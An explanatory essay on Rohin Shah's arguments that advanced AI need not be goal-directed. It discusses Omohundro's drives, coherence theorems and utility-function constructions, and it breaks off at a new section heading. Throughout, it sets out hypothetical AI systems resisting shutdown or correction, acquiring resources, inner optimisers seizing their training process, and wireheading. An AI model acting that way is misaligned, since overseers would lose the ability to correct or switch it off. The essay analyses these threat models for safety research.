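# AI safety without goal-directed agents, and whether competition forces developers to build them

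## The assumption that advanced AI must pursue a goal

A central worry in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, is that a system much more capable than people would pursue some goal, that its designers would get the goal slightly wrong, and that the system would be too good at pursuing it for anyone to step in. In four essays published in December 2018 and January 2019, Rohin Shah argued that a highly capable system need not pursue a goal of its own, so safety need not depend on giving it exactly the right one. But he also granted that economic efficiency would by default push developers towards goal-directed systems.

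In the podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, Perry introduced Shah as a fifth-year doctoral student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI who also wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on making AI systems do what people intend.

### The vocabulary

Writers on the subject take most of their terms from economics and machine learning. An agent is anything that takes actions in response to what it observes, and its *policy* is the full rule that determines which action it takes after any history. A vending machine has a policy. After one coin it waits; after two coins and a press of the third button it drops a chocolate bar. The history matters because pressing the same button without first inserting coins has a different result. Having a policy does not imply having a purpose, because one could write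 any policy as a very long table that lists the action for each history.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella might give 10 to staying dry without carrying one, 8 to staying dry while carrying one, and 0 to getting soaked. *Expected utility* is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has an expected utility of 8 whether or not it rains, so taking it is better. If the chance of rain is 10 per cent, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 9, so leaving it is better. An expected utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

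*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error. After an action the system receives a number, the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make actions that tended to bring more reward more likely. Similarly, a person learning an arcade game gets points as a reward, and one game is an *episode*, a bounded run of the task after which everything resets. In the textbook version, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with less weight on later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point counts 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. The *horizon* is how far ahead the optimisation takes rewards into account.

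An *instrumental subgoal* is something useful for almost any final goal. Earning money and staying alive would help both a person who wants to open a bakery and one who wants to sail round the world. For an AI system, the usual examples are staying switched on and gaining resources.

### The misspecified goal argument

Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) opens with what he calls the Misspecified Goal Argument for AI risk. He states it in one sentence, which comes apart into two premises:

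1. Very intelligent AI systems will be able to plan over the long term in order to achieve their goals.
2. If those goals are "even slightly misspecified", the system "will become adversarial and work against us".

A prediction of disaster needs two further premises that the sentence does not state. The system must have goals, and its builders must get them at least slightly wrong. The phrase "their goals" presupposes the first.

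Shah supports the second premise by arguing that the best behaviour for a slightly wrong goal can be very bad by the standard of the right one, even though a small error in an instruction usually does little harm. Suppose a call centre pays its staff a bonus per finished call. Some of them will start hanging up on difficult callers, but the damage ends when the manager notices and changes the bonus. A very capable system pursuing the same target would foresee the manager's correction. It would also have a reason to prevent it, because the correction would make it do worse by its current target. Shah therefore writes "adversarial" rather than "mistaken". He cites the slogan "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", about a robot sent on an errand, to make the same point.

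In reply to a reader's comment, Shah wrote that he agreed with this reasoning if the AI is assumed to have goals. The same reader asked who had made the argument, and Shah said he had looked briefly for a good citation and found none. His evidence that people held it came from conversations, especially with people who shared the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. The argument in this bare form is therefore his reconstruction, though its parts are easier to find in print.

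### Omohundro's drives

The claim that almost any goal leads to self-protection goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He posted *The Basic AI Drives* on his website in 2007, and it appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability) in February 2008. In the abstract, he claims to identify drives that will appear "in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

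Omohundro gave the reasoning in a ten-minute talk at the University of Memphis on 3 March 2008, and later put the transcript online as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal and whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. If such a system can alter its own software, he argued, it has a strong reason to improve it, since a better algorithm will help it for the rest of its existence. It also has a reason to be careful, because a change that corrupted its goal would make all its later actions worse by its present standard. So it will work out explicitly what its goals are. Goals can conflict, however, and a robot meant to play both chess and checkers needs some way to weigh one against the other, which a utility function provides.

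A *coherence argument* says that someone whose choices break the rules of expected utility theory can end up with sure losses. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up better off by their own standards. He pointed out that markets and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that some competitor already exploits. An AI that examined its own design could look for all its inconsistencies in advance, and in the limit it would behave like the rational agent of economic theory.

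Several drives follow from this. A chess robot will act to stay on, because it can't play chess when switched off and so being off scores very low on its utility function. It will try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because they help with almost any goal. It will also protect its utility function from change, because the best way to maximise its present function is to keep it. Omohundro allowed three exceptions to this last drive. In one, an agent gains by adding a taste for retaliation to its utility function and letting its rivals see it, which makes its threat credible.

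Much of this chain is plausible once one accepts the definition, but the definition already includes a goal. A program that proves or disproves statements from a database and then stops does not obviously qualify as an intelligent system in Omohundro's sense, however hard its theorems. "Any design" therefore means any design among systems that already act in the world to achieve a goal. The long time horizon is also assumed. The chess robot in Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) has a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible, with no time limit. His shortest version, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), starts "If your goal is to play good chess" and concludes that you should try to keep yourself from being turned off. The logic is right, but it can't establish whether a given machine has such a goal.

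Later work repeated the conclusion, mostly without mentioning the condition. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to formalise Omohundro's case mathematically because they found the existing arguments "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical". They summarise him as arguing that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would by default have incentives to amass resources and computing power. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership, also drew on Omohundro's paper. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, interprets Omohundro as claiming that AIs of the existing kind are goal-seeking systems whose goals always justify the means, and rejects this view as misguided.

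In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Shah wrote that when he entered the field, he found a "pervasive assumption" in its literature that any superintelligent agent must be maximising some utility function over the long-term future. Authors seldom stated this assumption but drew inferences that depended on it, and an unstated premise is hard for a reader to question. This is one person's account of his reading, but it has some outside support. Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) disagreed with Shah's rebuttal but described the same line of thought, in which coherence arguments are the reason to expect advanced AI to tend towards goals. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) later stated the assumption explicitly as the first numbered premise of the case for existential risk and listed reasons for it.

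### Why the utility function seemed to be the only thing to get right

If advanced AI must pursue a goal, its designers can choose only its utility function, and only before they switch it on. A system much smarter than people would have found and repaired any inconsistency that people could exploit, so to them it would look like an expected utility maximiser. It would form its beliefs from evidence, which it would handle better than its makers, and choose its actions to maximise expected utility. Once running, it would resist changes to its utility function. If a slightly wrong function is disastrous, safety depends entirely on writing or learning the right one.

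Shah calls this project *ambitious value learning*. It means learning or writing down all of human values, then giving them to an AI to maximise. University of Cambridge's *Ambitious Value Learning* (2019), a reading group's announcement of its session on his essays, calls this the "traditional" agenda of AI safety. The organiser wrote that it is "almost the only way to solve the problem" if you think of your AI as long-term goal-oriented.

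Shah had worked on learning human values and had come to doubt the approach. The natural source of information about human values is human behaviour, but people are bad at getting what they want. Introducing an interview with Shah about his research, Filan (2020) explained that a program that assumes people act optimally will infer the wrong goals. The program could instead be built to account for how people fall short, but nobody knows exactly how they do.

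Someone who leaves the umbrella at home and gets drenched may not mind rain, may have misjudged the forecast, or may have forgotten. Watching the same person on more days helps less than one would hope, because the same behavior can fit opposite values. Let R be what a person values and p the way that person turns values into actions, so that an observer sees the policy π = p(R). Let −p be the planner that does, for any set of values, what p would do for the opposite values. Then −p acting on −R yields the same π. For example, a chess player who loses every game could be a weak player trying to win or a superb one trying to lose, and the full record of moves fits both. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how people err, and a wrong assumption leads to inferring the wrong values. One post in *Value Learning*, the series that includes Shah's four essays, is titled "Humans can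 be assigned any values whatsoever…".

A researcher facing this problem could keep looking for a better model of human error. Shah's 2019 paper for the machine learning conference ICML took this approach, trying to learn people's biases along with their goals. In "Goals vs Utility Functions", the chapter that contains the four essays, Shah also starts from the difficulty of ambitious value learning and asks why anyone thought an AI needed a utility function.

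### The four essays and the two claims

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, published in early December 2018, makes a mainly conceptual claim. It says that a system is goal-directed if one can predict what it will do in new situations by asking what would best achieve some goal, and that a system can be intelligent without fitting this description. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (3 December 2018) argues that every possible policy maximises some utility function, so learning that a system is an expected utility maximiser does not show whether it has goals in the worrying sense.

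Shah published *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* on 5 January 2019. He found good reasons to expect that people would build goal-directed agents by default, mainly economic efficiency, but none that made it inevitable. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, published on 7 January, proposed that researchers look for other designs. His candidates were systems that interpret instructions with common sense and follow them, systems that accept correction, and collections of bounded services. He did not claim to know how to build such systems, but argued that "we don't know enough yet to reject the possibility".

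The order of the essays follows a distinction that Shah draws in his 3 December essay. People who expect goal-directed AI may mean that intelligence implies goals, so that knowing a system is intelligent is enough to infer that it pursues something. Or they may mean that humans are particularly likely to build systems with goals. Both claims lead to the same forecast, so they are easy to confuse, but they call for different responses.

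If intelligence implied goals, every design for advanced AI would have them. Developers could not avoid this by choosing another architecture or by agreeing with competitors to hold back, and the only remaining protection would be to give the AI a correct goal, which is difficult. The claim that humans will build goal-directed AI depends instead on facts about customers, rivals and training methods. Those facts may be hard to change, but a developer who found a design without goals that did the same work could build it, and others could try to persuade the rest of the industry to do the same. Shah thought that the claim about intelligence is false and that the claim about humans is probably true by default. He described goal-directed superintelligence as likely but "not set in stone".

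Someone could reply, in Omohundro's spirit, that a thing without goals is not intelligent. Shah anticipated this and wrote that if intelligence includes goals by definition, he would rephrase his thesis to say that perhaps people should not build superintelligent AI, because they could build other things that are as useful and lack the risk. Defining intelligence this way does not affect whether people can build those alternatives.

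It is harder to say whether alternatives to goal-directed agents are available in practice. Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, commented under *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that goal-directed agents bring economic efficiency "for free", while any alternative has to solve efficiency and safety at once and may come to approximate a goal-directed agent anyway under competitive pressure. Shah mostly agreed that this was an advantage and called it a significant consideration. He was still more optimistic than Dai about the alternatives, partly because the known problems with goal-directed agents made him pessimistic about that approach in particular. Dai thought both approaches were about equally unpromising.

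## What makes behaviour goal-directed, as described in 2018

Whether there are useful alternatives to goal-directed agents depends partly on which systems count as goal-directed. Shah's first essay does not define the term. A later critique, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), says that Shah gives no formal definition and uses the phrase in roughly its intuitive sense. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah says it is unclear how to sort behaviour into goal-directed and not, and offers four intuitions, about search, generalisation, power and ignorance. Each identifies something real but gives the wrong answer in some cases.

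### Search over actions

In the simplest picture, a goal-directed agent considers the actions open to it, scores each by some measure of how good it is, and takes the one with the highest score. Examples are a chess program that compares the positions its moves lead to and a shopper who checks four supermarkets for the cheapest coffee. Such agents can be hard to stop because, if one route to a high score is blocked, the same search finds the next best.

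However, many people are goal-directed, and as Shah points out, nobody's brain contains an explicit goal that it uses to make choices. Someone can spend ten years trying to establish a restaurant without scoring a list of options against a fixed measure. An agent can therefore be goal-directed without this kind of search.

Search can also occur without anything one would want to call a goal. Shah's example is an agent that picks actions whose names begin with the letter "A". It fits the picture of search because it goes through its options, scores them and takes the best. Suppose a delivery robot of this kind has the options "advance", "brake" and "turn". It advances. If an engineer renames the first two "go forward" and "apply brakes", the robot stops, even though its surroundings and the effects of its actions are the same. This happens because it scores actions by their names and ignores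 their effects.

One commenter thought a small repair would exclude the letter "A" agent: the measure of goodness must not depend on how the agent represents its options, such as the names of actions or parts of its own code. The same repair would exclude a program that searches for a good policy but stops as soon as one of its memory registers holds a particular value, then outputs whichever policy it is considering. The commenter asked for an example of an agent that searches, lacks a goal, and does not rely on such a trick. Shah offered none in his reply, so the letter "A" agent is weaker evidence against the search picture than it first appears.

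Shah originally wrote in the essay that searching for the action with the highest "goodness" was sufficient, though not necessary, for being goal-directed. A reader objected that this would include approval-directed agents, which take the action they expect a human overseer to rate highest, because expected approval is a kind of goodness. Shah had wanted to count these agents as an alternative to goal-directed ones. He agreed with the objection and revised the essay to say that search is neither necessary nor sufficient. He later came to call approval-directed agents goal-directed, but still thought it important that their goals come from someone else.

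### Generalisation to new situations

Shah puts more weight on what an agent does when circumstances change. He compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One calculates its move from the position and the rules by a method called *minimax*. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. If someone copied the minimax program's moves into the table, the two programs would play every game identically.

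Minimax works backwards from the end of the game. A finished game has a value of +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won, and 0 if it is a draw. When it is X's turn, a position has the value of the highest-valued position X can move to. When it is O's turn, it has the value of the lowest-valued position O can move to, because O will choose what is worst for X. Repeating this back to the present gives a value for each move X could make now, and the program picks the move with the highest value.

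Shah gives no board, but one late position is enough to see the difference. X opens in the bottom left corner and O takes the centre. X takes the top middle, and O wastes a move on the bottom middle. X then takes the top left, which threatens to complete both the top row and the left column. O can block only one of them and takes the middle left. Three squares are still empty, and it is X's turn:

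```
 X | X | 1
---+---+---
 O | O | 2
---+---+---
 X | O | 3
```

Under the ordinary rule, square 1 completes the top row and wins, so it is worth +1. Square 2 blocks O's middle row. O must then take square 1 to stop the top row, X fills square 3, and the game is a draw, worth 0. Square 3 leaves the middle row open, so O completes it and X loses, which makes the move worth −1. The minimax program plays square 1, the same move the table lists.

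If someone reverses the rule at this point, so that whoever gets three in a row loses, X loses immediately by playing square 1. Square 2 also loses, because O replies at square 3 and leaves X only square 1. Square 3 leads to a draw, because O would lose by completing the middle row at square 2, so O takes square 1 and X fills square 2. The values are now −1, −1 and 0, so the minimax program plays square 3, which was the worst move under the original rule. The program that relies on the table still plays square 1 and loses.

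Shah used cases like this to characterise a goal-directed agent as one whose behaviour in new situations can be predicted by asking what would best achieve some goal. Assuming that the player is trying to win predicts the minimax program's moves under both rules, but the table's moves only under the old one. The worry that a powerful AI would stop people from switching it off is the same type of prediction, since it concerns a situation the system has not met before. Shah added that AI systems at the time were particularly bad at new situations, so in 2018 he was mostly describing something that did not yet exist.

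The characterisation needs a restriction on what counts as a goal. Without one, "take whatever action the table lists" is a goal too, and it predicts the second program perfectly under any rule. Shah calls this a weird, complicated goal that perhaps should not count. He wants "goal" to include things like human well-being and to exclude both "follow this particular policy" and "pick actions that start with the letter A", but he admits he does not know how to draw the line in theory. Requiring goals to be simple would exclude the table goal, which takes as long to state as the table itself, but not the letter "A" goal, which takes one short sentence.

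Simplicity also fails to exclude a pocket calculator. It gives the right answer to multiplications that nobody has typed in before, and "show the correct product" predicts what it will show. Taken literally, Shah's test seems to count this as a goal. Few people would call the calculator goal-directed, seemingly because the goal predicts only its responses to key presses. If it were pursuing correct products, one would expect it to do something when its battery ran low, but it does nothing. Whether something passes the test therefore depends heavily on how wide a range of new situations the test includes.

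This makes goal-directedness look like a matter of degree. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a short post from February 2020, compares Shah's two players with a distinction from psychology that appears in a standard reinforcement learning textbook. A habit is a response to a stimulus, while goal-directed behaviour depends on knowing what actions lead to. For example, a rat may have learned which way to turn at each junction of a maze, or it may have learned the layout of the maze and where the food is. The rat that knows the layout can change its route quickly when the maze changes. In the textbook's terms, it resembles *model-based* reinforcement learning, in which the system builds a model of its environment and learns from both simulated and real experience. The rat with the habit resembles *model-free* learning, which uses only real experience.

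The match is imperfect. A commenter on the post pointed out that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, programs that played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, learned without such a model and still seemed fairly goal-directed. The discussion also mentions an agent that gets through mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. It has no map and compares no options, but assuming that it is trying to get out correctly predicts that it will reach the exit of any maze whose walls all connect, including mazes it has never been in. But if it starts with its hand on a free-standing block of wall, it will circle the block for ever. It generalises further than a list of turns for one maze but less far than a person with a plan, and one commenter thought that goal-directedness was "definitely a continuous spectrum".

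### The goal behind the lookup table

On 1 December 2018 a commenter objected that a goal did go into the table, because someone had to work out which move to write in each entry. The commenter borrowed an argument about consciousness from Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008). Yudkowsky imagines a lookup table so large that it reproduces everything a particular human would say and do, including writing papers on consciousness. It seems absurd to call a table conscious, and he suggests asking instead how anyone got the right table.

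The obvious explanation for a lookup table that talks about consciousness is that somebody computed its entries from a description of a human brain. The table is then like a mobile phone, which can produce such talk because there is a person at the other end of the line. If somebody picked the table out of an enormous bin of random ones, the explanation lies in whatever recognised it as the right one. A philosopher who stipulates that the right table turned up by pure chance has chosen it by stipulating it. Similarly, a table that plays perfect noughts and crosses is very unlikely to exist unless a person or program aiming to win helped produce it.

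Shah accepted that some goal, specification or desire picks out the behaviour people want from the huge number of possible behaviours, but he replied that it need not be inside the AI system or be long-term. Whether the goal is inside the system matters for safety. When the rule changes, the person who wrote the table can write a new one, but the old table goes on listing the same moves. If someone wants to switch the program off, its author may have reasons to object, but nothing in the table depends on whether the program stays on. The commenter's point explains where the table's good play came from, while Shah's concern is with what the system will do next.

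He also noted that the table is "not that giant". Nine squares with three possible contents each allow at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, and many of those cannot occur in a game. By contrast, Yudkowsky calculated that a table covering every conversation of twenty remarks, with ten words per remark and a vocabulary of only 850 words, would need about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. No one could build such a table, so a system that copes with open-ended conversation must work out its responses in a more compact way. Being more compact doesn't by itself give the system a goal. In a smaller example of Yudkowsky's, a short program can replace a table of 10,000 entries for multiplying numbers up to 100, but the program has no more purpose than the table.

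### Power and resources

Shah treats the drives Omohundro described, such as a system's drive to gain resources or improve its own algorithms, as a consequence of having goals. Shah does not use them to define goal-directed behaviour, because power helps with a wide variety of goals and having a goal means being directed at a particular one.

The noughts-and-crosses programs support his view. A minimax program clearly plays to win, but it never acquires anything, because the game offers nothing to acquire and ends within nine moves. A savings account that reinvests its interest, by contrast, gains money every year without pursuing a goal. Identifying goal-directed behaviour by looking for growing power would therefore misclassify both.

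Power still matters to the misspecified goal argument because Shah thinks an AI system would probably have to accumulate power, resources or intelligence before it could cause a catastrophe. A system with a slightly wrong goal but no way or reason to gain influence would make mistakes that people could correct.

Shah found the idea most useful for thinking about *inner optimisers*. Training searches a very large space of programs, and it might find one that is itself an optimiser, but for a measure slightly different from the intended one. He gave standard deep reinforcement learning, with a long enough horizon and enough computing power, as a possible example. Such a program will probably do no great harm as long as the training process controls it. To do harm, it would have to take over that process, which looks a lot like gaining power. Shah called this discussion "extremely imprecise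 and vague", and it gives at most a reason to watch for power-seeking during training.

### Ignorance and the two readings

The last intuition is that we often say something wants an outcome because we have no better way to predict what it will do, and that this description becomes less appealing once we learn how the thing works. Similarly, a person who can name the weekday of any date seems brilliant until they explain the method. Shah's examples include rain and wind, which people once attributed to gods, and the complexity of living things, which seemed to require a designer until biologists understood natural selection. With that theory, they could make more detailed predictions, such as how long an evolutionary change should take.

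AI research has the same pattern. Before anyone has solved a hard problem, people can predict how a system that could solve it would behave only by asking what something trying to solve it would do. Once engineers know how the technique works, they can say where it will fail. For example, OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by playing against itself. Someone who knows this can guess that it never encountered certain tactics, such as standing still to turn invisible, and would handle them badly, which they could not predict just from its goal of winning.

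*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* is a thought experiment about the same mistake. A robot is programmed to find things that look blue and shoot them with a laser. The program doesn't minimise any quantity, but an onlooker will say that the robot wants there to be less blue in the world. When the robot does something that doesn't fit, the onlooker can amend the goal, for example to minimising whatever its visual system currently represents as blue, except in the case of holograms. The post compares this to overfitting a curve, where the line passes through every past observation but is useless for predicting the next one.

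Shah concludes that "best predicted by a goal" has two readings. It may be a statement about the observer, who knows so little about the system that a goal is the best available model, even if its predictions are poor. Or it may be a statement about the system, whose behaviour in new situations can be accurately predicted from the goal.

If the statement is about the observer, the misspecified goal argument has a serious problem. It would start from "we don't know how a superintelligent system would behave", assume that the system optimises a goal, and conclude that it would gather power and cause a catastrophe. Each step takes a rough model further from the cases where anyone has checked it, whereas our ignorance should make us more uncertain about extreme scenarios. Shah did not think anyone would endorse the argument in this form, but he suggested that people might be relying on it without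 noticing. He also mentioned another explanation for the same examples, that people simply equate intelligence with mystery.

Shah argued this further in his reply to the 2019 critic, who had proposed something close to this fourth intuition as an account of goal-directedness. Shah wrote that for many people without technical training, the best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal. Several of his relatives talk about their laptops that way, yet they need not worry that a laptop will take over the world. The critic answered that the account was also meant to explain why a mouse behaves like an agent, and mice are not dangerous either. On the critic's view, the danger grows with the optimising power of the best model. That is a reasonable answer about mice, but it leaves open whose model counts, since a repair technician and Shah's relatives would judge the same laptop differently.

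The argument is much stronger if the statement is about the system. If we have correctly predicted a system's behaviour in many unfamiliar situations by assuming it has a certain goal, we have some reason to trust the same method in one more, including when a person reaches for the off switch. Knowing how the system works would not remove the worry. A programmer who understands every line of the minimax program can still predict its moves well by asking what would win, and would have predicted square 3 after the rule changed. So the ignorance intuition can't fully explain why we attribute goals to things.

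Telling the readings apart requires new situations. Before the reversal, "it plays to win" described the minimax program and the table equally well, and no number of ordinary games would have distinguished them. The test is easy and safe in noughts and crosses. With a system capable enough to resist shutdown, nobody can safely test the situation that matters most, so researchers would have to extrapolate from milder cases or look inside the system.

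Shah also mentioned a definition that doesn't depend on an observer, under which a system is goal-directed if its behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. He thought this definition fails to capture the behaviour people worry about, and he devoted his second essay to explaining why.

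## Why intelligence alone does not imply goals

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah examines an argument that goes from intelligence to danger without mentioning goals. It has four steps:

1. If there is no utility function for which an agent's choices maximise expected utility, then in some situation the agent will accept a sure loss.
2. A superintelligent agent will not accept a sure loss that people could notice, because it would notice the same thing and correct it.
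3. So to people, a superintelligent agent will look like an expected utility maximiser.
4. An expected utility maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function is dangerous.

On step 2, Shah acknowledged that an agent might not fix a flaw if doing so would take too many resources. Even then, people would not find a flaw they could exploit.

Omohundro's traveller, who drives in circles between three cities, accepts a sure loss, and an example with prices shows how large such a loss can become. A shopper has an apple and 100 pence. She prefers a banana to an apple, a cherry to a banana, and an apple to a cherry, and will pay a penny each time to swap for the fruit she prefers. A trader sells her the banana, then the cherry, then the apple, which leaves her with an apple and 97 pence. After 33 rounds she has an apple and one penny, though she agreed to every trade and knew what she was getting.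 If she had refused them all, she would still have the apple and 100 pence. This is called a money pump, and her strategy is *dominated*, meaning that another strategy does better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. No utility function over fruit fits her choices, because it would have to assign the apple a higher number than itself.

Shah does not dispute this reasoning about losses. He objects that the term "expected utility maximiser" has a much broader meaning in step 3 than step 4 allows.

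### A utility function for a twitching robot

Take any policy at all, and let a history h contain everything the agent has observed and done so far. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise,

and add up U over time. The policy earns 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so it maximises U. Shah did not claim to have invented this construction, which others had published before.

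One of his examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it runs for three steps and at each step can either twitch (T) or press a lever that releases a coin (P). Its policy is to twitch no matter what has happened before. A second robot's policy is to twitch, then press, then twitch. The table gives the total for each possible run under the U built from each robot's policy, and under a third utility function that counts coins.

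| Run | U of the twitching robot | U of the second robot | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| TTP | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| TPT | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| TPP | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PTT | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PTP | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| PPT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PPP | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Each robot gets a perfect score on its own function, and such a function can be written for every other policy too. There are seven histories after which the robot may have to choose: one at the start, two after one action and four after two. That makes 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, including ones chosen at random. Knowing only that the robot maximises some utility function doesn't rule out any of the 128, but knowing that it maximises coins lets you predict PPP. You have to know the policy before you can write down U, so U doesn't help you predict what the robot will do in a new situation.

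The shopper, too, may have wanted that exact sequence of trades. Grace, restating Shah's point, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They have spent money to end up where they started, but they may simply have wanted a few days in Paris.

Shah argued that even a twitching robot could in principle be intelligent. It might have an excellent model of the world and know which actions would bring about which outcomes, without any of that knowledge affecting what it did. He fully agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but the argument was meant to work from intelligence alone, without assumptions about what people would build. He also conceded that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would probably be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be relatively simple, and he thought simple functions were particularly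 likely to lead to goal-directed behaviour.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed

If every policy maximises some utility function, it is puzzling that economists regard expected utility theory as having any content. The theorem usually cited is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, which concerns preferences between *lotteries*, or gambles with known probabilities. They proved that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

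- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative is the same in both gambles.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

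These axioms let us use one observed choice to predict others. Suppose someone likes tea best and water least, and is indifferent between a guaranteed coffee and a 60 per cent chance of tea, with water otherwise. If tea is worth 10 and water 0, coffee is worth 6. We can then predict that this person will choose a 70 per cent chance of tea over the coffee, and the coffee over a 50 per cent chance of tea.

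The prediction depends on coffee being the same outcome in each choice. If an outcome is a whole history of the universe, no outcome comes up twice, because each history includes all the earlier choices. And if the world is deterministic, there are no gambles, so the only remaining requirement is that preferences be transitive. An observer can meet that requirement by ranking the history the agent chose above those it didn't choose.

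The theorem is more interesting when outcomes are states, or snapshots of the world at one time. But Shah thought that utility functions over snapshots can't capture everything people care about. For example, a snapshot of someone with £20 in their pocket may not show whether they earned it or stole it. He also saw no reason to assume that an AI would have such a utility function.

Shah also doubted that an AI must have preferences in the ordinary sense. One could define its preferences by asking which of two histories it would choose if it had plenty of time to think. But one could ask the same question about a thermostat or a rock. Anyone who replies that rocks don't choose needs an account of choosing that includes AI systems and excludes rocks, and he found it unclear how to give one.

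### Instrumental subgoals and Goodhart's law

The usual reasons for fearing maximisers don't apply to all 128 robots. Shah pointed out that Omohundro's drives follow from having a goal. Coherence arguments would establish only that a system maximises some utility function, which doesn't by itself imply that the system will protect itself.

Suppose the lever robots run for ten steps, and a person reaches for the off switch at the second step. The robot that maximises coins gets two coins if it keeps pressing and lets the person finish, but nine if it spends the second step blocking the person's hand, so it has a reason to resist. The twitching robot scores 1 for each step at which it follows its policy. If it lets the person finish, it twitches twice, goes off, and does nothing for eight steps. Its policy is to do nothing after being turned off, so those steps also score 1 and the total is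 10. Blocking the hand would score 0 at that step and leave a total of 9, so it has no reason to resist.

Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it, supports the worry that maximising a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Shah first replied that if every behaviour maximises some utility function, this argument would wrongly imply that every behaviour is catastrophic. He then imagined a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. That error results only in a sore toe. An error becomes disastrous when it concerns a high-level concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Functions built from such concepts are a small and special class, and they do lead to goal-directed behaviour.

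Shah treated *wireheading*, in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal, as a problem for systems that explicitly maximise the sum of their rewards however they get them. He noted Daniel Dewey's argument that the problem goes away if the system uses its current standard of evaluation to judge any proposed change to that standard. But he admitted he didn't know how to build systems that reliably avoid wireheading.

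### Limiting what a utility function can reward

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo compared Shah's case with Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. He concluded that Shah was broadly correct but that the issue was more complex than Shah made out. Ngo later noted that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he stood by the essay's general argument.

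A reviewer of Shah's essay agreed that "it maximises utility" is empty unless one restricts the class of utility functions, and thought researchers should look for the right restriction. The reviewer also doubted that Yudkowsky had meant what Shah was refuting, and read him as saying that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility maximisation is the right model for it. If so, Shah's construction does not refute Yudkowsky's claim, but the claim can't be used to show that an AI will have goals.

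John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), worked out what follows if value depends only on the final state, with no reward along the way. Suppose a robot can move between a kitchen, a hall and a study at every step, but always stays where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it could end in the hall but ends in the kitchen, so if its policy is optimal, the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the hall. If it starts in the hall, the same reasoning makes the hall worth at least as much as the kitchen, so the two are worth the same, and so is the study. The policy is therefore optimal only if it makes no difference where the robot ends up. The same applies to a twitching robot that never leaves the room, so under this restriction, the claim that it maximises utility does rule out its preferring to end up in one room over another.

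Wentworth and Lorell said explicitly that their result depends on assigning value only to final states. If rewards are allowed at every step, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards, as in Shah's construction. One reader showed how easily the restriction can be lost. Suppose an agent goes to prize room A when it enters by the front door and to room B when it enters by the side door, though it could reach both rooms from either door. If only the rooms have value, this is inconsistent unless the rooms are equally good. But if the description of the final state includes the route taken, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different states, and the inconsistency disappears.

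Wentworth argued that a utility function compatible with an ordinary system's behaviour mostly concerns details close to the system in time and space. In his view, a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must be at least approximately a maximiser in a less trivial sense, because it must behave as if it valued things far away. This seems right, and it identifies systems to which coherence arguments apply non-trivially. But it assumes a system that steers the distant future, and the argument from intelligence needed to establish that advanced AI will be such a system. Another commenter raised the same objection, asking why anyone should think that a superintelligence would come from the worrying subset of maximisers.

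### Grace's force towards coherence

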